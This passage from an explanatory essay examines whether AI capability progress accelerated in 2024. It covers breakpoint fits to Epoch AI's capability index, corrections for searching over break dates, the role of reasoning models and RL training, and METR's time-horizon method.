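The first figure is an evidence ratio, meaning that the two-segment fit has 13.5 times as much support as the straight line. Montana State University's *Multi-model inference* notes that such statements are conditional on the set of models and the data. If the true trend is neither a straight line nor a line with one bend, the ratio only shows which of the two comes closer to it.

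The figure of 5.7 approximates a Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data is under one model than under the other. Kass and Raftery (1995) call the approximation from BIC a rough one. A Bayes factor multiplies the odds someone held before seeing the data. Another commenter on the LessWrong post suggested starting from odds such as 4 to 1 in favour of the straight line. A factor of 5.7 would turn those into odds of 1.4 to 1 in favour of the bend, or a probability of 59%. Someone who began with even odds would end at 85%. So the result should make sceptics considerably more confident in the bend, but it would leave many of them unsure.

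AIC and BIC can disagree because AIC is designed to pick the model that will predict best, while BIC is designed to pick the true model as the data grows, if that model is among the candidates. Aho et al. note that no method can fully achieve both goals. Here, both criteria favor the same model, but by different margins.

The margin also depends on whether AIC is corrected for the small sample. Many statisticians add 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1) to AIC when there are few data points (*n*) per parameter (*k*). For these two fits, the correction would lower the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 4, or to about 2 if the unknown size of the scatter also counts as a parameter. Both AIC and BIC treat the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, although it was the best of 5,000 candidates. Hansen explains that an unknown breakpoint needs a special test.

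### How certain are the slopes and the date?

Epoch AI used two bootstraps. The first created 2,000 resamples, each by drawing 17 times at random, with replacement, from the 17 records. A typical resample contains about 11 different records. The two-segment fit had the lower AIC in 90% of resamples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

These shares show that the result doesn't depend on any one release. They are not probabilities that progress really sped up, because if the 17 scores formed a bend by chance, most resamples of them would contain the same bend.

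The second bootstrap resampled all the models and identified the record-holders again in each sample. If a sample leaves out Gemini 3 Pro, for example, the best score stays at GPT-5 Pro's 150.3 until GPT-5.2 raises it to 152.0 in December 2025. Refitting the two segments to each new best-score line gave these intervals.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the breakpoint (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
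| Slope after the breakpoint (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up factor | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

"Nearly twice as fast" is therefore the middle of a wide range, which runs from an increase of less than a third to a tripling of the pace. Most of the uncertainty comes from the earlier slope, because dividing by 6 instead of 11 makes a large difference.

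The date of the change is even less certain. Its interval spans 17 months, from three days after the release of GPT-4 to about three weeks before the release of o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI observes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but its best estimate of the date is five months too early for the first of them to have caused the change, so a causal link would need other evidence.

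This kind of fit often gives unstable dates. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who had worked a lot with bent lines, predicted that the breakpoint in METR's data would vary by several months if the fit were repeated with some points left out. Refits that each dropped a random fifth of the points confirmed this. The middle half of the estimated dates fell between February and May 2024, but one in twenty fell around the start of 2023 or earlier. Epoch AI ran its own two-segment fit on METR's data and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, about half a year after the median date from the refits.

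The intervals in the table are probably too narrow. According to Epoch AI's description, the second bootstrap resamples the models but keeps their scores fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty in each score. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI accounted for this uncertainty by refitting its trend lines to 500 bootstrap versions of the ECI itself.

### The missing smooth curve

Four of the six records before the breakpoint come from the period before 2023, when data are sparse, but Epoch AI reported that excluding pre-2023 models did not substantially change its conclusions. It also cautioned that the single factor behind the ECI is hard to interpret.

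The most important limit Epoch AI acknowledged is that it never compared the two-segment fit with a smoothly accelerating curve. A bent line fits almost any upward-curving series better than a straight one does, whether or not the series has a corner. The invented growing-slope series from earlier (100, 104, 112, 124, 140, 160, 184) has no corner. Its best straight line leaves a sum of squared residuals of 336. Adding a bend at year 3 cuts that to 26, with a slope of 7.5 before the bend and 20.5 after it. An analyst who compared only those two fits would report that the pace nearly tripled in year 3.

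The AIC and BIC results are therefore evidence against a constant pace, but much weaker evidence that the pace changed on a particular date. Epoch AI left smooth curves for future work and included several of them in its April 2026 comparison.

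## How often does the test report a speed-up that did not happen?

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so anyone who uses it to test for acceleration needs to know how often the test reports a change of pace in a steady series. This false-alarm rate can't be measured on real benchmark data, because nobody knows the true pace. Ho and colleagues therefore ran their test on artificial data whose pace they had chosen.

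### Artificial data with a known answer

In a typical simulation, 600 models come out at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Their capability rises in a straight line until the start of 2027 and twice as fast from then on, with a random error for each model. The difficulty of 30 benchmarks rises steadily throughout. Each model gets scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation drops scores below 5% or above 95%.

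The test uses only these scores. It estimates each model's capability, picks out the frontier models and fits a two-segment line, searching for the best breakpoint. It reports a speed-up if the speed-up factor exceeds 2.0.

With moderate noise, the test usually flagged a doubling of pace within two to three months if every model sped up. Noise affected the delay most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The share of models that sped up mattered less. Detection was 27% faster when all of them did than when only a quarter did. To the researchers' surprise, the size of the acceleration made little difference. Perhaps the fit needs a few new records after the change, whatever its size.

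In the paper's example, capability normally rises by 3.5 units in ten years, so doubling the pace adds an extra 0.09 units in the first three months. The random error has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the extra gain is less than two standard deviations. If the errors were four times as large, it would be less than half a standard deviation.

Ho and colleagues then ran the test on data with no acceleration. It reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed. The test probably detects real speed-ups quickly and reports false ones often because its rule uses only the ratio of the two slopes, not their uncertainty. A slope based on a few months of releases is very uncertain.

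An alarm is therefore weak evidence of a speed-up. Even if the test caught every real doubling, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely after a real one as in a steady series (100% against 38%). Someone who thought a speed-up had a 20% chance of being real would then raise that to about 40% after an alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

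On the real data, the test gave a factor of 1.95, which was below the threshold for reporting a speed-up. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the factor to about 1.7. A threshold low enough to count either result as a speed-up would also have produced more false alarms.

The 38% doesn't apply directly to Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, which judged the bend by AIC and BIC instead of by a threshold for the speed-up factor. The simulated errors also followed a normal distribution, while the real ones passed one normality test and failed three. But both analyses searched for the breakpoint, and statisticians have studied the effect of such searches for decades.

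### Why searching for the date inflates the result

The Chow test is the classic method when an analyst chooses the date of a possible change before looking at the data. It compares the fit with and without a change at that date and summarises the improvement as an F-statistic. The critical value is the level that F exceeds in only 5% of series with no change in trend.

An analyst who tests every possible date for a speed-up and keeps the one with the strongest result is choosing the largest of many F-statistics. Even if scores rise at a steady rate, random errors will make a few of them dip, and the analyst will pick the date that makes the dip look most like a speed-up. The largest F-statistic therefore exceeds the ordinary critical value much more than 5% of the time.

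The usual theory fails here because, if the pace is constant, there is no breakpoint to estimate. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, showed that the test statistic then follows a non-standard distribution and calculated critical values for it. Andrews (2003) published a corrected table under the same title. For a change in one coefficient, the 5% critical value is 3.79 for a known date. It rises to 8.68 for a search over the middle 70% of the data and 9.11 for the middle 80%.

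Even these values can be too low for short series. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) tested a forecasting equation for American GDP on about 50 years of quarterly data. Andrews's method gave a p-value (the chance of a result at least this large if nothing had changed) of 0.008. A bootstrap, which makes fewer assumptions about sample size, gave 0.106.

Hansen used a similar bootstrap in the study of government debt and growth. It has four steps:

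1. Fit a straight line and keep the residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a random number from a normal distribution, which gives an artificial series with no bend.
3. Fit a straight line and a bent line to that series, repeating the whole search for the breakpoint, and record the F-statistic.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose F is at least as large as the real one.

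The F statistic from the real data was 5.66. The breakpoint in that study was a level of debt, not a date. If the level had been fixed in advance, the p-value would have been about 0.02, but the bootstrap, which repeated the search over debt levels, gave 0.15. This result doesn't rule out a bend, because in Hansen's simulations the test would detect a bend of the estimated size only about 70% of the time.

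### How strong is the 2024 bend after this correction?

Epoch AI did not publish an F-statistic, but the 42% cut in the residual sum, which its AIC values imply, is enough to work one out. Treating the breakpoint as known leaves three coefficients to estimate, so:

F = (RSS₁ − RSS₂) / (RSS₂ / (17 − 3)) ≈ 10.0

Here RSS₁ is the residual sum of squares for the straight line, and RSS₂ is the same sum for the two-segment fit. The ordinary 5% critical value is 4.6 and the ordinary p-value is about 0.007. On that basis, the evidence for a bend looks very strong.

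Epoch AI's search covered the middle 80% of the dates, so the matching value in Andrews's table is 9.11. The result is still higher, but only slightly. The comparison is rough because Andrews's table assumes a long series and explanatory variables without a trend, while this series has 17 points and its explanatory variable is time.

A better approximation uses the 17 actual dates. Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended earlier work on this problem to linear models with an unknown amount of scatter. The approach puts an upper limit on the p-value by adding two terms. The first is the chance that F is already above the observed value at the earliest date tried. The second is the expected number of times that it climbs past that value as the date moves along. For a bent line through 17 points, this gives:

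p ≤ P(F₁,₁₄ > F) + (L/π)(1 + F/14)^(−13/2)

P(F₁,₁₄ > F) is the ordinary p-value. L measures how much the shape of the bend changes over the search range, and is about 3.6 radians for these dates. With F at 10.0, the two terms are 0.007 and 0.035, which add up to a p-value of about 0.04, six times the ordinary one.

The same formula gives a false-alarm rate for other rules that an analyst might apply to these 17 dates.

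| Rule for reporting a bend | Cut in residual sum needed | False alarms, date fixed in advance | False alarms, date found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower AIC | 21% | 7% | up to 33% |
| Ordinary 5% F-test | 25% | 5% | up to 23% |
| Lower BIC | 28% | 3% | up to 17% |
| Andrews's 5% value | 39% | 1% | up to 5% |
| As large as the actual bend | 42% | 0.7% | up to 4% |

About half of these false alarms would be slowdowns, so false speed-ups are about half as common. Even so, a lower AIC alone is poor evidence of acceleration, since a steady series could produce it about one time in six. The actual bend is much larger than AIC or BIC requires, and it is still moderately good evidence against a constant pace after allowing for the search.

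### Why 17 records are worth less than 17 measurements

The table assumes that the errors in the 17 scores are independent and equally large. Errors in record scores are not independent, because a model joins the list of records only by beating every earlier model.

GPT-3.5, for example, scored 118.6 in March 2022, with an interval from 104 to 122. That score was well above both fitted lines. Google's PaLM scored 114.6 three weeks later and would have set a record if GPT-3.5 had scored a few points lower. As it is, the list of records has no entry between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a year later. If GPT-3.5's score was too high by chance, the error not only made one point too high but also kept later points off the list that would have pulled the line back down. Such an error flattens the line for a while and makes the next stretch look steeper.

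The index scores are also linked because they are all estimated in one fit. An error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty therefore shifts the score of every model that took it.

After the two-segment fit, the gaps between the records and the fitted line have a correlation of about 0.2 from one record to the next. With so few points, this could easily be chance. If it is real, then by a common rule of thumb the 17 records carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. F would then fall to about 6, well short of the 9 or so needed to allow for the search. The records therefore give some reason to doubt a constant pace, but they can't rule it out, and there are too few of them to measure the correlation on which the answer depends.

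### A test that allows for the search

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built the correction into their analysis in *TasteVal*. The TasteVal benchmark uses eight AI research tasks to measure how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested proposes experiments, and a separate AI agent, the same one for every model, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts is the baseline.

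The benchmark has two main measures. The compute multiplier compares how much chip time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares their final scores, regardless of how much chip time they used.

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends to the logarithms of both measures for 17 models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. They tried a break at every release that left at least three models on each side, fitted a separate line to each side, and kept the largest F-statistic. They then repeated the scan on 3,000 artificial series, made by resampling the residuals around a single straight line.

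| Measure | Largest F | p-value from the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 26.5 | below 0.001 |
| Performance multiplier | 7.2 | 0.12 |

Both scans peaked at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, but only the compute multiplier had a significant break. The other scan's F of 7.2 would have had a p-value of about 0.008 if the date had been chosen in advance, so an analyst who skipped the correction for searching across dates would have reported two breaks instead of one.

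But the bootstrap treats the models' errors as independent, and Jaffe and Sherburn report that the uncertainties in their estimates are highly correlated because every model faces the same few tasks. They also checked the break in other ways, including comparing every model directly with the experts instead of through intermediate reference models. In nearly all of these checks, at least 91% of resamples still had a break by the 5% standard. The share fell to 82% when they left out the two newest models.

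They also searched for the break date again in every resample when they calculated the uncertainty in the later trend's doubling time. The 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months. Fixing the date at 11 December would have narrowed it to 2.3–4.8 months and made the estimate look more precise than it is.

### Better ways to watch for a change

Ho and colleagues describe their detection rule as ad hoc and suggest borrowing from the literature on time series and sequential tests. One simple improvement is to use the evidence from every candidate date, not only the best one. *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative* (Andrews and Ploberger, 1994) derives tests that, in large samples, have the best average power to detect a change whose date is unknown. According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, tests based on the largest statistic have much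 less power than tests that average over the dates.

Sequential tests account for people rerunning the analysis whenever new models come out. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Monthly tests on a growing data set overlap, so the rate would be lower, but still well above 5%. Running each of the twelve tests at the 0.4% level keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but a real speed-up then takes longer to detect.

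A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is designed for this kind of monitoring. The analyst fits a trend to past data, forecasts each new flagship model's score, and records how many standard errors the actual score lies above the forecast. The analyst then subtracts an allowance, such as 0.5, from each of these numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero whenever it would turn negative. If six successive models score 0.3, −0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6 standard errors above the forecast, the total goes 0, 0, 0.7, 1.6, 2.0, 3.1. With an alarm level of 3, the sixth model triggers the alarm, although no single score was two standard errors above the forecast. The analyst can choose the level in advance by simulating series with no speed-up and deciding how many false alarms to accept.

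The simplest remedy is to specify the whole test, including the date, models, scale and threshold, before the data arrives. The critical value then needs no correction for searching, and with 17 independent points it would be 4.6 instead of about 9. Epoch AI went partway towards this in its 2026 comparison of curves by judging them on how well they predicted data not used in the fit.

Ho and colleagues also extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's models. But they made this forecast in hindsight, and they chose the date because reasoning models were about to appear.

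## Was the change in 2024 a single step, and what caused it?

The evidence against a constant pace doesn't show whether the best score jumped once in 2024, started rising at a faster but steady rate, or started rising at a rate that keeps increasing. To distinguish between these possibilities, Epoch AI compared eight curves in April 2026, including smooth ones that its December 2025 test had left out.

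### Eight curves, judged by their predictions

In the formulas below, *y* is the score, *t* is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are parameters that the fit estimates.

| Curve | Formula | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | constant |
| Reasoning split | one straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest | constant within each group |
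| Piecewise linear | straight or bent once, whichever has the lower BIC | constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | rises by less and less each year |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | rises in a way that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | rises by a fixed percentage each year |
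| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

A flexible curve can follow past scores closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves on scores that it had not used to fit them, with a procedure called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it works like this:

1. Fit each curve to the records up to June 2024.
2. Use each curve to predict the later records.
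3. For the records in the next six months, square the errors, average them and take the square root.
4. Add the next record to the fitted data and repeat.
5. Average the errors from all the rounds. The curve with the lowest average wins.

The current ECI scores, plus GPT-3.5's earlier score of 118.6, illustrate one round. A straight line fitted to the six records from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by 4.2 points a year. It predicts 130.2 for o1-mini in September 2024 and 131.3 for o1 in December. They scored 136.6 and 142.7, so the error for this round is 9.3 points.

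Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index that Epoch AI built from several maths benchmarks. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The main conclusions held for all four ways Epoch AI prepared the data. A single straight line predicted best on the remaining measure, the coding test WeirdML V2.

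Epoch AI tested how secure the top-ranked curve was by dropping one release at a time and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat it in at least 5% of these reruns counted as a close rival. With 20 releases, 5% is a single rerun, so one unusual model can be enough to make a curve count as a close rival. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the pace increased than that it increased in a single step.

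The people who proposed the reasoning split also already knew what had happened, an advantage that cross-validation can't remove. Cross-validation hides the later scores from the fit, but a forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to put on a second line and no way of knowing that one would be needed. The three positive results also overlap, since the ECI and the maths index share some maths benchmarks.

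Epoch AI required all five smooth curves to bend upwards or stay straight, and none of the eight curves compared levels off like an S-curve. The comparison could therefore detect many kinds of acceleration, but it was unlikely to favor a pattern in which progress surges and then fades.

### Faster than before, but still accelerating?

In September 2026, Epoch AI compared reasoning and non-reasoning models again using newer data. It fitted separate lines to 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setting models without reasoning. The lines have slopes of 14 and 6 points a year, respectively, and were 4.7 points apart on the day o1-mini was released.

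On this account, the change in 2024 was both a step and a lasting increase in slope. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the older line would have been. The step accounts for about 5 of those points and the steeper slope for about 13.

Progress has been faster since 2024 than before, but that doesn't mean it is still accelerating. If the pace had kept growing after September 2024, the reasoning records would curve upwards, and they do show a faint pattern of this kind. o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, near the two ends, are each about 1.6 points above the line, while GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025, is 2.2 points below it.

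The pattern is only weak evidence of acceleration. A quadratic curve fitted to the 13 records rises at a pace that grows from about 12 to about 16 points a year, but it lowers the residual sum of squares only from 14.7 to 13.2. That is a 10% reduction, less than the roughly 14% needed for an extra parameter to lower AIC. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the yearly change in pace runs from about −2 to +7 points a year, so the records are consistent with a slight slowdown, a constant pace or a considerable acceleration.

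Scores also did not surge at the end of the data. No model released between mid-June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5. By late August the trend line had reached 165, but the best score was still within Epoch AI's prediction interval for the next record.

### Why a forced join gives too early a date

If reasoning models caused the change, the breakpoint of 8 April 2024 in Epoch AI's December 2025 fit is awkwardly early. Much of the discrepancy could come from the shape of the fit. Because its two segments have to meet, it has no way to represent a jump. Take an invented series that gains 1 point per step up to time 4, then jumps, and gains 2 points per step from time 5:

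0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16

The best-fitting bent line through these scores bends at about time 3.3, although nothing unusual happened before time 4. Its slope after the bend is 2.3 instead of 2, because it can only make up the jump by rising more steeply.

A continuous fit dates the change too early whenever a series jumps up to a steeper line. The steeper line, extended backwards, meets the older one before the jump, and the fit's breakpoint is pulled towards that meeting point. Epoch AI's September 2026 lines differ by 4.7 points on the day of o1-mini's release and by 7.8 points a year in slope. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.6 years, so the lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before there were any reasoning models.

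Two separate straight lines, with a jump allowed at o1-mini, fit the 17 records that Epoch AI used in December 2025 slightly better than a bent line with its breakpoint in April 2024. The residual sums are 133 and 138, and both models have four parameters, so there is no reason to prefer April on these data. In the two-line fit, scores jump by 4.7 points and the slope rises from 8.3 to 13.5 points a year, a speed-up factor of about 1.6, compared with 1.85 for the bent line. Replacing the probably misdated Gemini 1.5 Pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise the jump to about 5.6 points.

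Reasoning models do not fully explain the change in 2024, because models without reasoning also improved quickly that year. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, from March 2023 to February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's slope of 6 points a year for these models averages the two periods. Without GPT-4, the slope would be about 11 points a year, much closer to the 14 for reasoning models.

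There are at least two possible explanations for this. Something other than long written reasoning may have sped up progress from the spring of 2024, or GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead for its time, and other models took the flat year to catch up. GPT-4's score is also uncertain. If its true score were 121, the bottom of its 90% interval, the flat year would mostly disappear and the slope for models without reasoning would be nearly 9 points a year. The size of the change in slope therefore depends heavily on one model from 2023.

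METR's measurements give some support to an earlier cause. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not write out a long chain of reasoning, had a time horizon of about 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview, a reasoning model released a month earlier. The intervals overlap widely, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at least keeping up on software tasks. Some observers suspected that Anthropic had already used RL to train it on coding problems. If they were right, RL could have begun to raise scores before any developer released a reasoning model.

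### How large was the step within a single model family?

Comparing pairs of related models released close together isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing trend lines, which also reflect everything else that changed during 2024. These pairs are from Epoch AI's September 2026 list.

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Time between releases | Gain in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | o1 | 4 weeks | 13.3 |
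| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 months | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 weeks | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking | same day | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6 weeks | 1.0 |

At the older pace of 6 points a year, four months would add only 2 points. In four of the five families, the gain is much larger than the time between releases can explain, and the median gain, 6.6 points, is roughly comparable to the 4.7-point step between the trend lines. The gains vary widely between families, though, and outsiders have to guess how closely some of the models are related.

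Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) expresses the gain as the amount of extra training computation that would have had the same effect. It fits an S-curve relating scores to the computation used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It then finds how much computation the curve requires to reach the reasoning model's score and divides that by the amount the ordinary model used. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times as much pre-training computation to match o1.

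The estimates for the two Claude models range from no gain to a factor of 100, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thinks that such reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training computation than the models they came from. That is far less computation than training a model ten times as large would take, which helps to explain why every model that set a record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

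The distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not sharp. DeepSeek trained V3, a non-reasoning model, partly on the output of an early version of its reasoning model R1, so V3 gained some of the benefits of reasoning training. If other developers did the same, non-reasoning models would improve faster, and the step between the two groups would look smaller than it was.

### RL training or longer answers?

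Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps to separate the effects of RL training and longer thinking, because users can switch its extended thinking off. Epoch AI compared both modes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It measured the gains as multiples of training computation and concluded that the RL training and longer thinking contributed about equally.

Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, objects that this comparison overstates the effect of the RL training. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers about twice as long as its predecessor's. Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the length of its output, extended the trend back to the older model's typical length, and counted only the remaining gap as the effect of RL.

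| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer output (percentage points) | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

By this accounting, most of the gain comes from longer outputs, which users pay for again with every question. Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of output length, so each equal gain required multiplying the length by the same factor.

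The share of the gain credited to training or to longer output depends on what the comparison holds fixed. RL training also taught the model to make good use of chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long, as Ord points out. The older model would probably not have gained 28 points on MATH Level 5 if someone had just made it write more. Most of the improvement required both the training and the longer output, so a percentage split measures how much of the gain comes with a higher running cost, but doesn't identify a cause that would have worked alone. Developers can also convert gains from longer output into gains from training by training later models on the best long solutions that earlier ones found.

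Both analyses compare an ordinary model with its first reasoning successor, so they explain the step but not why later reasoning models kept improving at 14 points a year. Explaining that would require comparing successive generations of reasoning models that differ only in the amount of RL, and only the developers have the data.

Tests of models without written reasoning give a hint about the slope. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer easy maths problems immediately and applied METR's time-horizon method to the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at only about 3.5 minutes, and the best horizon had doubled about every nine months.

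Greenblatt's time horizon for models answering without written reasoning grew more slowly than METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. It should have grown quickly if larger or better pre-trained models had caused the recent speed-up. This suggests that the extra pace depends heavily on models writing out their reasoning. However, the two measures use different tasks, so their doubling times need not match. Greenblatt also had no timed human attempts and relied on Opus 4.5's estimates of how long each problem would take a typical entrant in an American maths competition.

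Another possible explanation is that the tests changed. The Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that a shared measurement artefact could explain why both the ECI and METR's time horizons sped up in 2024. Because testing shifted towards newer benchmarks that year, such an artefact plausibly explains part of the change in slope. It is a poor explanation of the whole step, because the ECI also shows a gain of at least 5.7 points in three of the four pairs of related models released within six weeks of each other. But the ECI could exaggerate the gain if it heavily weights the kinds of task that RL improves most.

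### A new pace or a temporary boost?

How long the faster pace can last depends on what caused it. Developers began RL training on a very small scale, so they could increase it many times over before it added much to their costs. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, as it did between o1 and o3, it would soon match the largest training runs in size, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training computation, about fourfold a year, and progress might slow.

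Ord reaches a similar conclusion in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* by comparing costs. He finds that a 10,000-fold increase in RL training compute improves performance about as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Developers can afford increases that large when they start with very little RL compute, but such increases soon become impractical. Further gains would then have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive.

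The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* uses this argument to forecast slower progress in 2026 or 2027. A temporary boost would still put time horizons permanently ahead of the old trend. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make them about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. If growth then returned to its old rate, the episode would look like a single step on a chart covering several decades.

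So far, growth in the ECI has not returned to its old pace. The record scores of reasoning models stay close to one straight line until June 2026, after RL growth might have had to slow. This is evidence against an early slowdown in results, but not against the cost argument, since developers could have made up for slower RL growth with better methods, larger models or longer answers.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, go further and argue that a plateau fits METR's data as well as continued exponential growth does. They treat a model's time horizon as the product of two technologies:

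*h* = γ₁ · *base* · (1 + γ₂ · *reasoning*)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the *reasoning* term is zero for models without it. In the preferred version, each technology follows an S-curve over time. As progress in ordinary models slows, reasoning starts to grow quickly and keeps the product rising. A series of such inventions can look like one steady exponential trend as long as new ones keep arriving.

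A step and a faster slope could both come from a new technology, which brings an immediate gain, then rapid improvement, and eventually a plateau. A fit of this pattern puts the turning point, after which growth slows, in November 2024 for ordinary models and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

The idea of a plateau is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to the 15 record-setting models and found that its turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its value at the turning point. The best measured time horizon on that date was about an hour and a half, so the implied ceiling is roughly three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in their data, exceeded that ceiling with a time horizon of 4.8 hours, and METR estimated around 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

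The fit was vulnerable to this because it minimised errors in minutes instead of in logarithms. A five-minute error counts the same for GPT-5, whose horizon is more than two hours, as for GPT-4, whose horizon was about five minutes. The last few models therefore determine most of the curve, and a short lull among them can look like a ceiling. Ge and colleagues present the exercise as a warning that exponential forecasts are fragile, and say that continued exponential growth remains plausible. Their later turning point, in June 2026, is harder to check because by then the longest horizons were beyond what METR's tasks could measure reliably.

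## Does the length of task that AI can finish show the same speed-up?

METR's time horizon is a second test of the 2024 speed-up. It uses different tasks from the ECI, and its unit, human working time, is easier to interpret than an ECI point. The best time horizon has grown faster since about 2024 than before. But part of the difference between METR's published growth rates comes from changes to its tasks, and the measure shares some weaknesses with the ECI.

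### From timed people to a time horizon

The measurement starts with how long people take. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections:

- SWAA has 66 one-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script.
- HCAST supplied 97 tasks of between one minute and about 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours.
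- RE-Bench has a handful of machine-learning research problems, each rated at 8 hours.

For most tasks, METR timed skilled people and took the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Rein, one of the researchers, said in the interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026) that some people take much longer than others, and that the geometric mean stops them from dominating the result. If three people take one, one and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is 3.3 hours.

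Filan objected that timing only people who succeed hides some of the difficulty. Someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may need only a couple of minutes, about as long as most people need to multiply 67 by 34 by hand. But far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out because AI models already answer questions that very few people can answer, yet still fail at long, ordinary jobs.

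Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, β is the slope and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%.

Suppose a model completes 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20% of tasks that take four hours. The odds of success are 4 to 1 on the shorter tasks and 1 to 4 on the longer ones, so the 50% point lies halfway between the two task lengths on a logarithmic scale. The time horizon is therefore one hour, which is four times 15 minutes and a quarter of four hours. Making a task four times as long divides the odds by four, so β is 1 and the formula simplifies to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*). It predicts success on 98% of one-minute tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks.

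Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was close to this example. Kwa and colleagues estimated that its time horizon was 59 minutes and that it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes.

A model with a 50% success rate usually succeeds consistently on some tasks and fails consistently on others. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always fails at another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Extra attempts therefore add little information, and the precision of a time horizon depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

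### From doubling time to yearly growth

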